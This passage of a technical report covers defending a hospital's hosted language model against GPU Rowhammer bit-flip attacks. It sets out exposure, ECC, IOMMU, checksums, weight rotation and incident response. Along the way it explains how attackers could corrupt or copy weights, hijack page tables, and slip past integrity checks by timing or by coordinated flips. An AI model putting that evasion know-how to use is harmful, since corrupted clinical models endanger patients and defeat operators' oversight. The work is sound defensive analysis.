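| **Fact that would change it** | Only the hospital's programs use the card | A user can run code through the serving software | The provider runs customers' code on the same machines |

On the time-shared A6000, the hospital's weights take up 16 of the card's 48 gigabytes, which leaves plenty of room for other users' data. Hu and colleagues found bit flips on 16 of the 17 A6000s they tested. If those cards were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of vulnerable A6000s would be 71% to nearly 100%. The hospital should therefore assume that its card is vulnerable. With ECC off, an attacker might need only minutes to ruin the model's answers or copy the model, which was trained on patient records.

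Turning on ECC would lower the hospital's exposure to moderate, because the published attack then takes days instead of minutes. Hiding the name of the base model would hardly change it. The exposure depends mainly on who else can run code on the card. If the provider confirmed that only the hospital's own programs use it, and the hospital trusted those programs, the exposure would drop to low, even though the memory would be just as vulnerable.

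The dedicated HBM instance has two independent barriers against Rowhammer: no working attack on HBM has been published, and the hospital shares its card with no other tenant. An attacker would have to overcome both, so no single discovery about Rowhammer on the card would change the verdict. A flaw in the serving program would change it, because a user who could run code inside that program could rewrite the weights directly, without Rowhammer.

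The hospital needs to confirm what "dedicated" means in its contract, since a provider could use the word for one partition of a card. Even a small service may be able to afford a whole card. Hyperstack's page advertised one type of H100 at $2.40 an hour, or about $1,750 a month.

The closed frontier model is the least exposed of the three, but could do the most harm if corrupted. Its weights aren't public, and its users send text. Its low exposure depends on the provider keeping other people's code off the machines that serve the model, which customers have to take largely on trust. Some providers also rent capacity from cloud companies, so other tenants may be a concern there too, as they are for the hospital.

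If the provider did run customers' programs on those machines, the type of memory would matter a great deal. Keeping the weights private would give limited protection, because an attacker who took over a GPU's page tables could read whatever part of the model was on that GPU. A large model is normally split across many GPUs, so each would hold only a fraction of the weights, but corrupting that fraction could still spoil every answer from that copy of the model.

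## Choosing protections and checking that they work

An operator should start with protections that take away something the attacker needs, because those work even if nobody is monitoring the system. The operator should then add checks that detect attacks, and leave changes to the model itself until last, because they protect only some of its weights.

### Keep other people's code off the card

If the hospital has a GPU to itself, no other tenant can run code on the GPU that holds its model weights, and the type of memory matters much less. The Next Web reports that the GPUThor researchers advise operators not to share a physical GPU between tenants who don't trust one another.

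The hospital pays for this by renting GPU capacity it doesn't use. A service that needs a quarter of a GPU could pay up to four times as much for a whole one. According to The Next Web, short-term GPU capacity costs about twice as much as long-term capacity, so a hospital that runs its assistant all year could offset some of the extra cost with a longer contract.

Isolation can fail if the hospital's own work brings untrusted code onto the card that runs the assistant. A training script may pull in a malicious package, a downloaded model may include its own code, or someone may let an AI agent run programs there. It is safest to run only the assistant on that card. Isolation can also lapse if the provider moves the hospital's container to a shared machine during maintenance.

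Unexplained memory use is one sign of a lapse. If the hospital's serving program has reserved 40 gigabytes but 46 are in use on the card, another program is probably running there. An idle program may use too little memory to notice, so the hospital should also get the arrangement in writing and check it again after every move or restart.

### Turn on error correction

ECC repairs single flipped bits, which removes nearly all the flips that Rowhammer produces. Enabling it on an A6000 would use 6.25% of the GPU's memory, or 3 of its 48 gigabytes, and slow inference by up to 10%.

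NVIDIA's advice on ECC has changed since the first attack. NVIDIA answered customers' questions about Rowhammer in its *Security Notice* (2025), which The Register's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025) dates to 9 July. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes the notice's statement that researchers had attacked an A6000 without system-level ECC enabled, and that enabling it "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". NVIDIA also cautioned, according to The Hacker News (2025), that the risk depends on the memory chip, the platform and the system's settings.

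NVIDIA issued its second notice on 21 August 2026, after Lin and colleagues had told the company in April that GPUThor could get past ECC. OSG summarises the new advice:

- Turn on ECC and the IOMMU together.
- Use data-centre products where the stakes are higher.
- Monitor memory errors, unexpected resets and retired memory rows.
- Review who shares each GPU.

ECC is now one of several layers of protection, whereas the first notice presented it as the remedy. OSG adds that a driver update alone won't fix the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware. Since 1 October 2026, NVIDIA has published its security bulletins only on GitHub, so an operator who relies on an old bookmark could miss the next change.

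When ECC fails to protect a card, it is most often because it is turned off. Hellstrom (2025), in *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards*, notes that NVIDIA's newer Hopper and Blackwell cards have ECC on by default, but that an owner can turn it off. NVIDIA's management tool shows both the current setting and the setting after the next restart, and the hospital needs to check the current one. On an A6000, the hospital can also check the total memory, even from inside a container. With ECC on, the card should report about 45 gigabytes instead of 48.

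### Read the error counters

When ECC repairs a bit, the card adds one to a counter that any program on the machine can read. The hospital can record the counter every few minutes and look for jumps without administrator rights. The researchers advise treating a sudden rise as an attack in progress, according to The Next Web.

Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. An attack as heavy as GPUThor could soon cause that many. A count that has stayed at several thousand for a week therefore doesn't show that errors have stopped.

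When ECC detects an error it can't repair, the card retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares. A ninth such error in the same bank sets a flag that marks the card as defective, and the researchers' A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. Errors in that bank then come back after every reset, which makes them easier for an attacker to use. An operator who sees the flag should replace the card rather than reset it.

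Lin and colleagues designed one of their two methods of preparing an attack to avoid these detected errors, so a log without crashes doesn't rule out an attack. A silent error also doesn't cause the card to retire a row. The count of repaired errors is the better early warning, as long as somebody reads it before it stops.

### Turn on the IOMMU

The IOMMU makes it harder for somebody who controls the GPU to take over the server, but it doesn't protect weights on the card. With ECC on, the IOMMU left GPUThor with one memory error it could use to gain root, down from 27.

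NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover, but blocking it is not guaranteed. The IOMMU adds overhead mainly to transfers between the host and the GPU, and a model that is already loaded needs few large transfers.

This protection is easy to get wrong because it depends on settings in both the BIOS and the operating system. Linux has a pass-through mode in which the IOMMU is on but lets the host's own devices reach all of memory. OSG therefore tells administrators to confirm that the IOMMU is enforcing isolation. Blocked attempts normally appear in the system log, but an attack through the small area of memory that the GPU may legitimately use, as in GPUBreach, would not.

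Better protection against Rowhammer will have to come from new hardware. One option is stronger error correction, which can repair several wrong bits at once but takes more memory and bandwidth. Another is refresh management, in which the memory chip signals for a pause when a program activates one row too often. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the GDDR6 standard already includes refresh management, but a given card may not use it, so a hospital choosing its next card should ask the supplier whether it does.

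### Compare the weights with a trusted checksum

An integrity check can catch corruption that gets past these protections. A program reads the weights from GPU memory, computes a checksum and compares it with a trusted value. A good checksum changes if even one bit of the weights changes.

Many operators check only the model file. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper on backdoors, describes a thorough version of this check, in which the model's producer signs a list of checksums and the loader rejects any part of the file that doesn't match. The check flagged all six tables of weights that the researchers had altered, but it cannot detect changes made after loading. *FATCAT* (2026), a paper on hardware faults in robots, recommends repeating the checksum comparison on the weights in memory, at set intervals or when the model is idle.

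An A6000 can read the hospital's 16 gigabytes of weights in about 21 milliseconds, so reading them once a minute would use about 0.035% of the card's time (0.021 ÷ 60). Computing the checksum would add to this, but even a check that took ten times as long would use only about 0.35%.

That estimate assumes that the GPU runs the check. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that a standard checksum of a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on a CPU. At that speed, checking the hospital's model would take half a minute or more. The system would also have to copy the weights to host memory first, and somebody could alter them on the way.

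Checking before every token would take much longer, because each check would add a second pass through all the weights. *Rotated Robustness* measured the slowdown with RADAR, an older defence that compares small groups of weights with stored signatures. On a 7-billion-weight model, RADAR added 123% to the time for writing each token, but only 4% to the time for reading a prompt, when one pass through the weights serves many tokens. *SILK* (2026) proposes avoiding the extra pass by checking the data as it streams into the processor. The hospital can't install this because it needs a new accelerator design.

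If the hospital checks the weights once a minute, lasting corruption would typically spoil at most one answer before the next check, because its doctors ask 1,000 questions a day, or about 0.7 a minute. An attacker who can write freely to the card's memory could change a weight just after one check and restore it before the next. Randomly varying the interval makes this harder to time. An attacker with only Rowhammer would struggle to restore the weight, because weak cells usually flip in one direction.

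The choice of checksum also matters, because a simple one can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a check adds up 8-bit weights. One flipped sign bit turns 5 into −123, and another turns −100 into 28. The sum is −95 before and after, so the check passes. *Rotated Robustness* found a similar weakness in RADAR, where an attacker who knew the defence needed only two coordinated flips to recreate a known failure without changing the signature. A cryptographic checksum prevents this, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of weights with the same checksum.

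### Where to keep the trusted value

The trusted value has to be stored where the attacker can't change it, because anyone who can change both the weights and the value can make them match. A separate server that the GPU machine can't log in to would work.

The checksum of the model file usually won't match that of the weights in memory, because the serving engine may have merged, rearranged or quantised them. The operator can get a reference checksum by loading the verified file on an isolated machine, with the same engine version and settings, and computing the checksum there. Computing it on the shared card after loading is simpler, but if a bit flips before then, the damaged weights become the trusted ones.

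Operators who reload the model every night should run the check just before the restart, because the restart erases the evidence of a successful attack.

### What a weight check misses

Several attacks leave the weights untouched.

The KV cache changes with every request, so it has no fixed checksum. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) instead computes a checksum when a shared block is complete and checks it each time another request reuses the block. If the block has changed, the system discards it and recomputes it from the weights. The table that assigns blocks to requests also changes constantly. The best protection for the table is to install vLLM's security updates, since vLLM's maintainers have confirmed the flaw that BlockJack exploits.

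Program code on the GPU doesn't normally change while the model is serving, so the operator could include it in the same check. That would catch an attack like the altered cuBLAS instruction, unless the attacker had also altered the checking program.

Attacks on page tables are the hardest to guard against, because the checking program may read a clean copy of the weights while the model reads a corrupted one. A check that runs on the GPU can't be fully trusted if the GPU is hijacked, but it still catches hardware faults and attackers who can only flip bits.

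### Make the model harder to break

*Rotated Robustness*, first released in March 2026, tries to reduce the harm that a flipped bit can do. A flip does the most damage when the weight multiplies an unusually large input, so the method spreads that input over many others. If **X** is a layer's inputs and **W** its weights, the layer normally computes **Y** = **XW**. The method uses a rotation **Q**, a table of numbers for which **QQ**ᵀ = **I**, to rewrite this as

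**Y** = (**XQ**)(**Q**ᵀ**W**).

The operator stores the rotated weights **Q**ᵀ**W** in advance, without retraining the model, and the GPU rotates the inputs during inference. The two rotations cancel, so the output stays the same apart from rounding.

Without the rotation, flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight can add an error of 7.68 to the output when the input is 6. In the smallest model tested, the rotation spreads that input over 512 positions, so each gets 6 ÷ √512, or about 0.27. The same flip then adds an error of about 0.34 from that input.

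The researchers repeated the search that had broken all eight unprotected models within 18 flips, this time using the exact rotated weights. Six of the protected models survived all 100 flips, and the other two broke at 79 and 99. Protection increased the time to read a prompt by 5% to 14%, the time to write each token by 0.5% to 10%, and storage by less than 0.6%.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knew every detail of the defence, but only on a narrow task. They took single-bit failures from the unprotected models and counted how many flips the attacker would need to recreate each one. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B.

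| Defence | Flips to recreate the failure | Added time to read a prompt | Added time per token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | – |
| RADAR (signatures for groups of weights) | 2 | 4.4% | 123% |
| FaR (rewired connections) | 6 | 434% | 118% |
| QuaRot (a rotation designed for quantisation) | 12,341 | 22.7% | 5.6% |
| Rotated Robustness | 6,133 | 6.1% | 4.8% |

The timings for FaR and RADAR come from the researchers' own GPU implementations, so better-tuned ones might run faster. QuaRot wasn't designed to stop attacks, but it withstood them as well as the new method on the five larger models, so an operator who already uses it may have much of the benefit.

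However, a real attacker would look for a new failure rather than recreate an old one, possibly by targeting parts of the model that the rotation doesn't cover. Those include the scale factors of quantised weights, and the paper cites an attack in which changing one scale factor corrupts a whole group of weights. Nobody has tested the defence against an attacker who is free to look for new failures.

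The experiments used 8-bit weights. The method probably wouldn't help much with a model stored in FP16, because flipping a weight's top exponent bit can overwhelm a layer's output even when the input is small.

Rotation might also invalidate a grey-box attacker's list of weight positions, because a position found in the public model no longer corresponds to the same weight. But the rotation depends on which inputs are large, and an attacker could estimate that from the public model, so this effect also needs to be tested.

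Almalky and colleagues report the other model-level result. They used their own attack to choose which weights to protect in Mistral-7B, running the search three times and marking the weights it found as protected before the next run. Each search needed more flips than the last, but the attack succeeded every time. The attacker adapted to the defence in a limited sense, because each new search avoided the protected weights, but the researchers used only their own search method. They also don't specify how an operator would protect the weights. A frequent checksum over that short list would take little compute, though an attacker could then target other weights.

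Neither defence makes much difference to somebody who has taken over the page tables and can rewrite any weight.

### What confidential computing promises

Some providers offer confidential computing, which is meant to protect a customer's data even from the provider's own staff. The hardware keeps other software out of the customer's workload and can produce a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the hardware, firmware and security settings. This is worth having for a hospital worried about insiders.

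Confidential computing does not by itself guarantee that model weights stay correct. Encryption stops people from reading data, but detecting a change requires an extra tag that the hardware checks whenever it reads the data back. NVIDIA's H100 protects data in its own memory mainly with access controls rather than encryption, and Rowhammer can flip a bit without breaking those controls. Attestation describes the system's configuration, so it doesn't show that a particular weight is still correct an hour later.

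There is little evidence on how well confidential computing would protect against GPU Rowhammer, because the successful attacks were on older cards that don't have it. Lin and colleagues mention confidential computing only to cite research finding that communication between the CPU and GPU could leak data. The hospital should ask the provider whether the hardware detects a changed bit in GPU memory, and what happens to the running model if it does. If the provider has no clear answer, the hospital should keep its own integrity checks.

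### Test the answers

Regularly sending test questions through the live service can catch some problems that a checksum misses, because answering them uses the weights, the code and the memory tables together.

The number of test questions needed to detect corruption depends on the share of answers it changes. If that share is *p*, a set of *n* unrelated questions misses the corruption with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Twenty questions would miss damage to one answer in five about 1% of the time, and damage to one answer in 500 about 96% of the time. Sending 20 questions four times a day would add 8% to the hospital's 1,000 daily questions.

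The test questions should include the drugs and decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, and the operator should keep them private and change some of them regularly. Recording the length and speed of each answer takes almost no extra work and would reveal attacks that make answers endless or slow. If the engine can return token probabilities, comparing them is more sensitive than comparing text, since a small error may shift the probabilities without changing the words. Small differences also occur on a healthy service when it groups requests differently, so the operator needs to measure the normal range before setting an alarm.

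If a service runs several copies of the model and two disagree, the operator knows something is wrong but needs a third copy or the trusted file to tell which one is at fault. Copies that loaded the same damaged backup from host memory would agree with each other, so comparing them would not reveal the damage.

### Attack or failing hardware?

Memory errors can also occur without an attack. A stray particle can flip a bit once, and an ageing chip can produce errors for weeks. The table shows the pattern to expect from each cause on a card with ECC on, based on how each fault works rather than on an experiment.

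| | Stray error | Failing memory | Rowhammer | Somebody with write access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repaired-error count** | Rises by one | Rises again and again, often at the same place | Jumps while one particular program is running | Doesn't move because of the change itself |
| **Changes found in the weights** | Almost never any | Rarely any | Rare; three or more wrong bits close together | Any number, perhaps whole weights |
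| **Long memory test with no other programs on the card** | Clean | Errors return | Clean | Clean |

With ECC off there is no count to consult, and the changed weights themselves become the main clue. If five FP16 weights have changed and the top exponent bit has flipped in all five, the probability of that happening by chance is

(1/16)⁵, or about one in a million.

An attacker probably chose those bits. Scattered changes in unimportant bits are more likely to come from faulty hardware, but they could also come from a clumsy attack or one still in preparation.

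The provider's records of when and where programs ran matter as much to an investigation as the corrupted bits. If errors rise only when one customer's program runs, and stop when that program moves elsewhere, the memory is unlikely to be failing by itself. The hospital usually can't see those records, so its contract should require the provider to keep them and hand over what an investigation needs.

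### When a check fails

The following order protects patients and keeps the evidence that an immediate restart would erase:

1. Stop sending questions to the suspect copy, but leave it loaded. Switch the doctors to a clean copy on another machine, or tell them that the assistant is unavailable.
2. Cut off the card's other users, and ask the provider to keep a record of who they were and what they were running. An attacker who is still there could restore the weights or copy them.
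3. Save the weights, the GPU's program code, the error counters and the logs to a separate machine. Some counters return to zero at a restart. Anyone saving the KV cache should handle it as patient data.
4. Compare the saved weights with the trusted copy on that separate machine, since the suspect one may give false results.
5. Reload from a verified file on different hardware. If the attacker may have had root, rebuild the old server from scratch and replace every password and key stored on it.
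6. Review the answers that the corrupted copy gave.

The last step can be by far the largest, because the hospital has to review every answer the model has given since it last passed a check. With hourly checks, that is about 42 answers. If nobody has checked the weights since the model was loaded two months ago, it is about 60,000. The small overhead of regular checks therefore seems worthwhile.

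To shorten the list, the hospital can use software to put the logged questions to a clean copy of the model and pass on to its doctors only the answers that differ in a way that could affect treatment. It can also run the saved, corrupted weights on an isolated machine and ask about many drugs and conditions, which may reveal a fault that no doctor has yet come across. Both checks depend on logs that record each question, its answer and which copy of the model produced it, so the hospital needs to set up those logs before anything goes wrong.
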